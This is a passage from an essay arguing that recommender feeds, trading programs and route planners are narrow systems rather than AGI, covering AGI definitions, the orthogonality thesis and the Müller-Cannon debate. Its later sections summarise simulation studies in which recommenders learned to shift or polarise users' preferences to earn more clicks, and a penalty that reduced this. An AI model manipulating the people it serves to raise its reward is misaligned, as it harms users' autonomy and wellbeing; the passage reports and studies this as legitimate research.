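The more serious difficulty is that a company gets its generality from its people. If every employee of a social media platform stopped work, the feed would keep ranking posts, since nobody approves each ranking. But nobody would answer a regulator, settle a lawsuit or notice that the feed had begun to do something strange. If the users left too, the software would have no new posts to rank and no reactions to learn from. Without people, a trading firm's programs would trade until they reached a limit and then stop. A delivery company's software would still plan the day's routes, but nobody would drive the vans.

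In each case, only narrow software remains. If the software were removed instead, the company would be slower and probably smaller, but it could still negotiate, hire, plan and deal with surprises, as the East India Company did with clerks and paper.

The thought experiment shows which parts of a company supply its breadth, but it doesn't prove that companies lack intelligence, since a brain without its neurons isn't intelligent either. Runciman calls states and corporations artificial because people construct them, and because the same design works in places as different as Denmark and South Korea. In that sense, a company may well be both artificial and generally intelligent. But whether AGI exists depends on what machines can do, and we learn nothing about that when a company answers a legal query by asking its lawyer.

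### A growing share of machinery

Those who see companies as AI reply that people make up a shrinking share of them. The Wolf Report's *The AIs are already among us* calls the presence of people in these systems "a design detail" and predicts that the ratio of non-human to human parts will keep rising. Runciman writes, more cautiously, that states and corporations have so far not escaped their human make-up, but that thinking machines may change this.

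Counting robots and workers is a poor way to judge whether a firm is a machine intelligence. O'Reilly notes that Amazon added 45,000 robots to its warehouses between 2014 and the middle of 2016, and nearly 250,000 human workers over the same period, or more than five people for each robot. Whether the robots' share rose depends on how many of each Amazon had at the start. Even if it did rise, robots that carry shelves have taken over none of the company's general thinking.

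Researchers could get better evidence by recording which kinds of decision a company leaves to software, how often employees overrule it, and whether they still have the authority to do so. If Hillis is right about rules in software, overruling will become rarer. That would show a loss of human influence but not generality, because a rigid rule can also be impossible to overrule. A better test of generality is how the software handles problems that nobody prepared for, such as a supplier's sudden bankruptcy or an unfamiliar law. If it could work out what to do about many different problems of this kind, and carry it out without an employee deciding anything, the company's breadth would no longer depend on its people. Researchers would still need to identify which software was responsible, because the company might have installed a general-purpose AI model while its feed and route planner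 remained as narrow as before.

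## The case that these systems are narrow tools and not AGI

One argument that these systems are not AGI is that they lack breadth, however well they do their jobs and however many people they reach. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to popularise the term, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI "by its definition is about generality". A recommender system may pick videos better than any human editor and yet be unable to do anything else, including things a child finds easy. We can reasonably guess that a colleague who plays chess well or has passed a law exam can also read a map and write a letter, but we can't safely make that kind of guess about a recommender system.

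Breadth also has practical consequences. The makers of a route planner know what work it will do because they built it for that work. A general system can take on jobs that its makers cannot foresee, so it could replace people in many occupations at once.

### A grid with two columns

The best-known version of this view is a grid that Legg and others at Google DeepMind first proposed in 2023. In "Levels of AGI", whose conference version is called *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) rate a system separately on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a program that writes English only with people who are fluent and literate in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard. To count as general, it must do so on a wide range of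 non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | an unskilled person, or somewhat better | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT and similar models |
| 2: Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
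| 4: Exceptional | top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

The examples and empty cells reflect the situation in 2023. Mechanical Turk is on the general side because its workers can do many kinds of job, but at Level 0 because the ability belongs to the workers. A large company would presumably go in the same cell.

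Morris and colleagues don't list a feed ranker, a trading program or a route planner in their grid, but all three belong in the narrow column. The fifteen reactions that X's ranker predicts are all versions of one task. The three systems' performance levels are harder to settle. X's ranker probably beats any human editor at predicting what people will click on, since no editor could learn the habits of hundreds of millions of users. But a close friend might do better at finding posts that a user will later be glad to have read, and the ranker's level would be lower if that were the task.

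Trading programs could be at almost any level of performance. A program that splits a large sale into smaller orders reacts faster than a human trader, but it should be judged by the average price it gets. A program that forecasts prices and steadily loses money does not qualify as competent.

The route planner is the hardest of these systems to rate. It searches through possible plans much as Stockfish, a chess program, searches through possible moves, and no dispatcher could match it on a few hundred parcels, which suggests Level 5. But it could also be regarded as ordinary software that follows a fixed procedure, like a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. On that view, it would be at Level 0. It belongs in the narrow column at either level.

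A system's level in the grid's general column is the standard it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so superhuman performance on one task does not bring it close to AGI. If there were 100 such tasks, a planner that beat everyone at planning delivery rounds but could not attempt the other 99 would have no level in the general column, and making it twice as good at planning would not change that. Its developers would have to make it able to do more of the other tasks. A language model that did 80 of the tasks slightly better than an unskilled person would be an "Emerging AGI", even if it planned routes badly.

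*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report from Google DeepMind, also makes generality a requirement for superintelligence. According to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, a superintelligence would have to outdo tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, in almost every field. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, don't qualify because they are not general enough.

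Calling these systems "tools" implies that people are in charge of them, which is a separate claim from calling them narrow. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on its own scale, where using a search engine counts as "AI as a Tool". Getting most of one's entertainment through a sophisticated recommender is one level higher, at "AI as a Consultant", because the software plays a substantive role whenever the person calls on it. They think a narrow system at expert level would probably be enough for this, and they list radicalisation and targeted manipulation among the risks. A trading program seems to rank higher still, since it does the work while people set limits and occasionally step in. All three kinds of system are narrow, but "tool" understates how much some of them do without being asked.

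### Those who think AGI has arrived

Some writers agree that breadth is the test of AGI and think language models have already passed it. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) compares the chatbots of its day to ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it for many kinds of calculations, unlike earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer.

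Agüera y Arcas and Norvig found five kinds of breadth in language models: topics, tasks, languages, modalities (forms of input and output such as text, images and sound) and "instructability". Instructability means that a user can describe a new task, or give a few examples, and the model will attempt it without further training. They contrast language models with MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment, and with Deep Blue, which only played chess.

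A social media feed does better on this list than one might expect, because it can rank posts on any topic, in many languages, with or without pictures. But ranking is its only kind of task, and nobody can instruct it to do another. X's feed predicts fifteen reactions, but its engineers chose all fifteen, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig hold that a model trained on several tasks is still narrow if engineers chose the tasks beforehand.

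Morris and colleagues replied that a general system must also perform reliably. They classed a model that can write code or do mathematics, but often makes mistakes, as only an "Emerging AGI".

The same claim appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, in a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they assess general intelligence by looking for breadth (abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each). They then consider three tiers of evidence. The first is adequate conversation of the kind Turing's test requires, the second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They conclude that the best language models meet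 the first two tiers, and they don't demand the third because few humans meet it.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a commentary by Chen and his co-authors on general intelligence: "a pocket calculator lacks it, despite superhuman ability at calculations." They admit that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, but they think people can recognise clear cases without one. A recommender system is much like the calculator in that it is extremely good at one thing.

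They also deny that intelligence requires autonomy, comparing language models to the Oracle of Delphi, who answered only when asked. The case for YouTube as an intelligent agent is nearly the reverse, because it rests on autonomy and does not require breadth.

In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a look-up table with a stored answer for every possible question could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Daniel Story objected that the commentary defines AGI by what humans can do and then calls it biased to require bodily skills. Either objection, if correct, would weaken the case for language models without strengthening the case for feeds. Maudlin's also counts against Cristianini and colleagues, since they too infer intelligence from behaviour.

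In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition and that there is no generally accepted test. The evidence it reviews includes ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so that it has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. A feed ranker could not attempt the test, because it can only score posts.

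*Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg thinks the announcement was premature. The institute, which Legg helps direct, reserves the term AGI for a system with every cognitive ability of the human brain. According to its launch essay, today's systems still fail at some basic tasks.

Legg and Huang disagree about language models, but a recommendation feed is not a borderline case of AGI under either position. People who say AGI is here mean that something changed when models began to do tasks nobody had trained them for. If ranking posts or executing trades were enough, AGI would have arrived decades before Huang announced it.

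### Ten abilities and a recommender

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI using ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retaining new information.

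A recommender system has something like this ability. Memory storage includes remembering a person's preferences and applying them over time without a reminder, and a feed can draw on years of a user's clicks. The list also includes "adaptation", which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. Psychologists test it with a card-sorting game in which the player learns only whether each move was right or wrong. GPT-5 also scored zero on adaptation, while a recommender continually infers people's tastes from feedback. A recommender also searches, compares and calculates very quickly, and speed is the tenth ability on the list.

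A generous marker might therefore give a recommender one point for adaptation, about one for remembering preferences and three for speed, for a total of about 5 out of 100. A strict marker would give it almost nothing, because the recommender can't take the tests. For example, one of the memory questions asks what was on the grocery list the user mentioned earlier, and a recommender has no way to receive that question.

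The route planner has a similar problem with the sample planning question, which asks for a 14-day trip to three European cities, with direct flights between only some of them and a friend to meet in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. Planning software could solve this easily once a person had turned it into variables and constraints, but understanding the request is part of the test. In any case, planning is worth only one point.

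A score of five points would make a recommender a partial form of AGI only in the sense that a pocket calculator is one. Different weights would not make it AGI, because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, the definition requires human-level ability across the whole profile. Weighting memory far more heavily than the other abilities could still raise a recommender's score, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn against relying on the total. They write that a model with 90 points and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the separate scores. A recommender would have nearly the opposite profile, with a long memory but little ability to do anything with it.

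### What forecasters mean by AGI

Most forecasts of AGI use definitions that exclude narrow systems from the start. Shane Legg set out a scale for AGI in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a podcast interview from December 2025. The Decoder summarises the scale in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including composing a symphony or developing a new scientific theory. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

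At the time of the interview, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years and defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

Legg also proposes a test in which a system must first pass every typical human cognitive task in a large collection. Teams of people with full access to the details of how it works then spend months looking for one it fails. They would need about a minute to find a task that a feed ranker fails.

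Someone who gives minimal AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028 has already assumed that YouTube's recommender, which exists now, is not an example of it. Because the forecast is about a different kind of system, it is not evidence against Cristianini's claim that the platform is an intelligent agent, and it doesn't show whether the platform does harm.

### Where the boundary could move

The line between the narrow and general columns is partly a choice. Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks make up the general column or what share of them a system must do, though they expect it to be very high. Their own examples show how hard the line is to draw. They class Alexa as narrow, although it can play music, set a timer, answer questions and switch off the lights. They put language models in both columns because, in 2023, these models were competent at a few tasks, such as writing short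 essays, and only emerging at most others.

One could replace the columns with a continuous scale, on which a feed would have a little generality and Alexa somewhat more. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call general intelligence continuous, but they also see "a meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general systems. Both can be true if the discontinuity is in what a user can ask for. A system that accepts new tasks in ordinary language differs from one with a fixed list of tasks, however long. That difference is a better reason for drawing a line than any particular number of tasks, and it puts feeds, trading programs and route planners on the narrow side.

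People can also draw the boundaries of a system in different ways. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any single model can. If a society can be AGI, then consisting of many programs and people doesn't rule a platform out. But the platform and its users would still have to be able to do most cognitive tasks together, which YouTube and its viewers can't.

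Narrow systems have a better chance of qualifying as AGI under economic definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work and uses the plural "highly autonomous systems". Read literally, this doesn't require a single program to do everything, so it could include a collection of narrow programs, one for each kind of job. Today's feeds, trading programs and route planners together are nowhere near covering most jobs.

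Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. He has in mind a system that researches a market, designs a product and negotiates with a manufacturer, but a trading program alone might pass. Even a program with no skill, placing fair bets until it reached $1 million or lost everything, would succeed about one time in ten. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered an even simpler standard, $100 billion in profit, which an advertising company with a good enough recommender could meet. Hendrycks and colleagues reject such definitions because narrow technologies, such as the iPhone, can also be very profitable. Chen and his co-authors likewise treat profit as a possible result of general intelligence, not part of its definition.

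A collection of narrow programs also needs someone to decide which program gets which job. AGI Society makes a related point about OpenAI's models, that the combined abilities of two systems are not necessarily the abilities of either one. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model produced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the company then used Astra to formalize and verify it. If a delivery company uses one program for its routes and another for its advertising, the generality comes from the person who notices that a problem belongs to neither.

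## Whether a single fixed objective rules a system out

A feed ranker increases one quantity and cannot evaluate whether that quantity is worth increasing, while people question their goals and sometimes change them. This difference may not be enough to show that a system with a single fixed objective can't be generally intelligent. If it were, the objectives of recommender systems, trading programs and route planners would rule them out, and nobody would need to count their abilities.

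### Having one goal and serving many

A system can serve many goals without having many of its own. A dog may care only about treats, but its owner can use them to teach it a dozen tricks. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter make a similar comparison in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their model agent has one goal, to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a number that indicates how well it is doing. They describe this goal as fixed in a narrow sense but flexible in a broader one, because the reward may come from winning a game in one setting and solving a puzzle in another.

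Most of a language model's early training rewards only the correct prediction of the next piece of text, yet the resulting model can attempt translation, programming and legal questions. X's feed is closer to a narrow system with many goals. One could call the fifteen reactions in its formula fifteen goals, but adding a sixteenth would not make the feed any more general.

### The orthogonality thesis

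Bostrom (2012) makes the general argument in *The Superintelligent Will* that a simple goal is compatible with great intelligence. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, where a final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a step towards something else.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. That skill doesn't depend on what the end is. A machine could search through possible plans equally well whether its goal was to cure a disease or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom also thinks simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values.

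Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent machine might not realise that counting sand is pointless. It could be superb at planning and still lack whatever else it takes to see this, or to care about it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. He may well be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, for example at getting all his operations scheduled for Tuesdays.

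Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception applies to a recommender system, because its goal is simple and has nothing to do with its own intelligence.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often defend it as a claim about theoretical possibility and then use it as if it showed that hostile AI was likely. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that a recommender system is highly intelligent just because a machine with a simple goal could be.

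### Hoang's argument

The mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang applied the thesis to recommender systems in *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?* (Grimes, 2020), an online discussion prompted by the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. People who worry about AGI often imagine a machine that pursues a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, with enormous skill, and they don't think the goal makes the machine stupid or harmless. Hoang argued that they therefore shouldn't dismiss a recommender system just because its task is simple. In his view, anyone who accepts the thesis and worries about AGI should worry about the most sophisticated maximization algorithms, which he thought were probably recommender systems at the time.

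Linch, another participant, replied that an AGI can by definition do everything a recommender system can do, and presumably more, so the case for thinking a recommender dangerous can't be stronger than the case for thinking an AGI dangerous. Hoang edited his comment and said he had meant only that maximizing a simple quantity doesn't prevent a recommender from becoming an AGI, and that one should not judge an algorithm's capability by the simplicity of its task.

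The narrower claim seems right, but it only removes an objection. A recommender's simple objective is not evidence for or against general intelligence. The "more" that Linch says an AGI can do is the breadth that a recommender would still have to acquire.

As positive evidence, Hoang said that companies had put far more money and computing power into recommender systems than into GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that year. That comparison is out of date as a guide to where the effort goes, because GPT-3 was a single model and investment has since grown. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate that funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) nearly octupled from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. Companies seldom report separately what they spend on recommenders, so outsiders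 cannot make an exact comparison. Even an exact one would be weak evidence of generality, since a company can spend billions on making a system better at one task.

He also pointed out that YouTube receives 500 hours of new video every minute, so nobody can view more than a tiny part of what its algorithms process. That is a good reason not to be confident about how the system behaves. But a system, such as a large company's tax software, can be hard to understand without being able to do many things.

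### A score for generality

Legg and Hutter proposed a formula that makes the difference between skill and breadth exact. They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then give it a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
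- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen "reference machine".
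- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each additional bit of complexity. The weights must differ because there are infinitely many environments, and they cannot all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple environments because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

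An invented example with four environments shows how a recommender scores. The complexities are unrealistically small to keep the arithmetic easy. The recommender is excellent at ordering posts and nearly useless elsewhere, while a second agent is mediocre at everything.

| Environment | K | Weight | Recommender's V | All-rounder's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a biased coin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
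| Escaping a small maze | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Playing noughts and crosses | 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ordering posts for a user | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Score** | | | **0.14** | **0.46** |

If the recommender collected the full reward of 1 for ordering posts, its score would rise only to 0.15. Legg and Hutter similarly say that Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess. They rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one, because that program would achieve at least something in almost every environment.

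Every agent in this framework has the same goal, which is to collect reward, so having a single goal doesn't lower the score of Deep Blue or the recommender. They score poorly because they can collect reward in so few environments. The result therefore depends on which part of a system is tested. X's finished ranker would do about as badly as Deep Blue, but the learning method behind it might do much better if engineers connected it to other actions and rewards.

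The result also depends on the weights. If ordering posts had a complexity of 1 bit and the other three environments had a complexity of 2 bits each, the recommender would score 0.49 and the all-rounder 0.37. If all four weights were equal, the all-rounder would again score higher, 0.45 to 0.30.

In the real formula, the weights come from the reference machine. Switching to another machine changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But the weight depends exponentially on complexity, so a difference of ten bits changes it by a factor of about a thousand. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any rule of behaviour a computer can follow, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that rule scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

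Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the favoured rule, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. A suitable reference machine gives this environment an extremely short description, and therefore nearly all the weight. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Joel Veness, who tried to make the measure usable in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), acknowledge that the original is only a theoretical definition and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The measure still helps show why great skill at one task adds so little to generality, but it cannot be used to determine how general a given recommender is, because K depends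 on the reference machine and someone could always choose one that favours ranking posts.

### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that the orthogonality thesis is plausible because it relies on a thin notion of intelligence. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens human survival from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each.

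Müller and Cannon conclude that the standard argument for existential risk from AI is invalid because its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise, that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, refers to general intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it. The second, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, refers to instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that somebody else has set. An agent with general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do.

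Their example of the difference is an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may see that winning isn't the point and let the child win, but a chess program will not, because it has no information about anything outside the board.

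If this argument is right, a fixed objective could disqualify a system after all. A feed ranker that can only look for better ways to increase engagement would be like the foot soldier, and more skill would never make it like the general.

The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that all intelligence can be regarded as instrumental. Suppose a superintelligent paperclip maker wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and the only standard it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching will nearly always look like a mistake. It would switch if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy all its paperclips if it refused and promised it many more if it agreed, but it would still be judging the choice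 by the number of paperclips.

Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a game-playing machine could realise that it can't win while switched off, but couldn't realise that some things matter more than winning. Häggström answers that the machine could consider the second thought and reject it, because the thought is false if "matters more" means "leads to more wins". He admits that the answer might be different if there are moral truths that hold whatever an agent's goals are, and he leaves that question open. He suggests that people change their goals so readily partly because they don't know clearly what their goals are.

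Deciding what counts as AGI does not require settling this dispute. An AGI has to do most of the cognitive tasks people can do, including weighing one goal against another, but it can do this well without adopting the goal it judges better. A lawyer can make the best case for a policy and still oppose it. A system with a fixed objective could likewise give good advice about which goals are worth having, if that advice earned it reward.

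The army example does show something that recommenders lack, which is a broad view of the problem. Fixing an app's slow search function might increase a feed's watch time more than any reordering of posts. A ranker cannot consider that fix, even though it would serve the ranker's own objective, because it can only score posts. Freedom to change its objective would not remove this limit.

Müller and Cannon say that highly capable, purely instrumental systems could do very significant damage if people design or use them badly, and that this may be the problem we actually face.

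### When one objective leads to strategy

A single objective can also produce more complicated behaviour than its makers intended. Suppose that a recommender can either satisfy a user's present tastes or change them. Satisfying her earns an average of 0.5 clicks today and 0.5 on her next visit. Changing her earns only 0.4 today, because she likes the unfamiliar suggestions less, but 0.9 next time, because her new tastes are easier to satisfy. If w is the weight that the recommender gives to the second visit, the totals are:

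satisfy her: 0.5 + 0.5w

change her: 0.4 + 0.9w

A recommender that ignores the future (w = 0) will satisfy her, because that earns 0.5 clicks rather than 0.4. If it counts both visits equally (w = 1), it will change her tastes instead, for a total of 1.3 clicks rather than 1.0. The choice switches at w = 0.25, where the 0.4 extra clicks on the second visit, weighted by w, offset the 0.1 lost on the first. If the change in her tastes were permanent, and each later visit counted w times as much as the one before, the threshold would fall to 0.2.

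The recommenders all maximize clicks and differ only in how far ahead they plan. Changing the user becomes an instrumental goal for the far-sighted recommender, even though nobody programmed it to manipulate her. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximize reward over time, might discover such strategies. Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups tested the idea on simulated users.

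### Simulated users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) observed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a program that predicts clicks can become more accurate either by improving its predictions or by making people easier to predict. They built a toy news site with several types of user. Showing someone an article increased that type's interest in similar articles, and types who disliked what they saw at the top of the page visited less often. A small neural network learned to predict the next click, with no reward for anything that happened later.

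The researchers then added a second layer of training but kept accuracy as the objective. They ran twenty copies of the network side by side, and every ten steps they replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. The networks became accurate faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed more quickly. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site. The second layer had in effect selected networks whose earlier choices had made their users more predictable.

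The additional drift appeared only in networks more than 60% accurate. In less accurate networks, the second layer reduced drift, which may mean that they were not capable enough to benefit from changing their users. Krueger and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by repeatedly moving each network to a different copy of the site, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in two simpler tests but failed on the news site.

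One of those simpler tests showed that a short horizon is not a complete safeguard. The program played a game in which a selfish move always earned more reward immediately but reduced the reward on the next turn. A program that maximized only the current turn's reward should always have been selfish. In three out of five runs, a program using Q-learning, a common method that estimates how much reward each action brings, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because the program usually repeated its last move, cooperative moves tended to follow other cooperative moves and so appeared to earn more reward than they did.

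In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) gave a recommender an explicit incentive to look ahead. It used Q-learning to maximize clicks over 30 successive recommendations to a simulated user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The five users ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. For example, the strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Each article from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75%.

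For the two left-wing users, the recommender learned to first test their tastes with left-wing and centrist articles, then show them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. Those articles made the users more partisan, so they clicked more often when it went back to left-wing articles. It learned to polarise every user except the centrist.

This could produce more clicks overall. At the starting rate, the strongly left-wing user would click on an average of 12 out of thirty left-wing articles. Suppose that ten right-wing articles were enough to raise the rate to the limit. The user would click on one of those ten and 15 of the remaining twenty articles, for a total of 16 clicks.

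In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues looked for a way to prevent such strategies. They compared an ordinary recommender with one that was penalized for shifting its simulated users' preferences in suspect ways. They then scored the recommendations against three sets of preferences: those the users ended up with, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

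| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender scored very well by the preferences it had helped to create, but slightly below zero by the users' original preferences. With the penalty, it scored about 30% lower on the first measure and far better on the other two. The pattern was the same when the researchers trained the recommenders on a simulation of the users instead, and the loss fell to about 14%. This is encouraging, but a company would have to accept the loss and decide which changes in taste are acceptable, since someone who develops an interest in politics or jazz through a feed may be glad of it.

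In the experiments on the news site and on political articles, the researchers built in the assumption that recommendations change users. Krueger and colleagues say so explicitly, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarisation greatly simplified. The results therefore show what software may learn to do if people respond in these ways. Only studies of real users, such as field experiments on feeds, can show whether people do respond like this.

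In the simulations, a system that pursues only clicks or accuracy can give up reward now for more later. Similarly, pricing programs in other simulations have learned to keep prices high with profit as their only objective. This is a kind of strategy, and it counts against the idea that a simple objective keeps a system simple. But it does not make the system general. The political recommender found a clever plan, but it could only choose between three sources.

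### How far ahead real feeds look

Whether a real feed could learn such a strategy depends partly on how far ahead it is trained to look. *Universal Intelligence* gives a rule of thumb for systems that discount future rewards at a constant rate. If the reward at each step counts 95% as much as the reward at the step before, the system looks about 20 steps ahead. For a feed, 20 steps could mean 20 posts, which a user might scroll past in a few minutes, or 20 daily visits, depending on what its designers count as a step.

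Companies rarely publish these details. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that major platforms, including Facebook, have begun to use recommenders based on reinforcement learning, but that isn't enough to tell how long the horizon is. In the 2020 discussion, another participant pointed out that a social media company has a financial reason to maximize the time people spend on its platform over a long period. X's published formula seems to have a much shorter horizon, since it has no term for how a post might change what the user will like next month.

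But X's staff also revise the weights in the formula. If a company tries several versions of a feed and keeps the one with the highest use after a month, it is selecting for results over a month, even if each version optimizes only for the next post. This resembles the second layer of training on the simulated news site, with employees in place of the program that copied the best networks. The employees could not tell from monthly use alone whether the winning version had suited its users better or had changed them.

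## How far recommender systems change what people choose and think

Researchers have changed the order of posts for randomly chosen users of working platforms and compared them with users whose feeds stayed the same. Ranking has a large effect on what people see and how long they stay on the platform. It has a smaller effect on what they think, and some of these experiments found none.

Even a small effect could matter because so many people use these systems. According to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, about 231 million American adults used Facebook each month in late 2020. If a change in the ranking altered the opinions of 1% of them, it would affect about 2.3 million people.

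People often cite a different figure, that recommendations drive 70% of viewing on YouTube. A YouTube executive gave that figure in 2018, so it is old and comes from the company itself. It also doesn't measure how much recommendations change what people watch. If a woman watches 100 videos, 70 of them from recommendations, but would have found 50 of those 70 anyway through searches and subscriptions, the recommender changed only 20 of her choices.

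### Taking the ranking away

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users either to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, or to the usual ranked feed. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the US presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, was a partner in the research.

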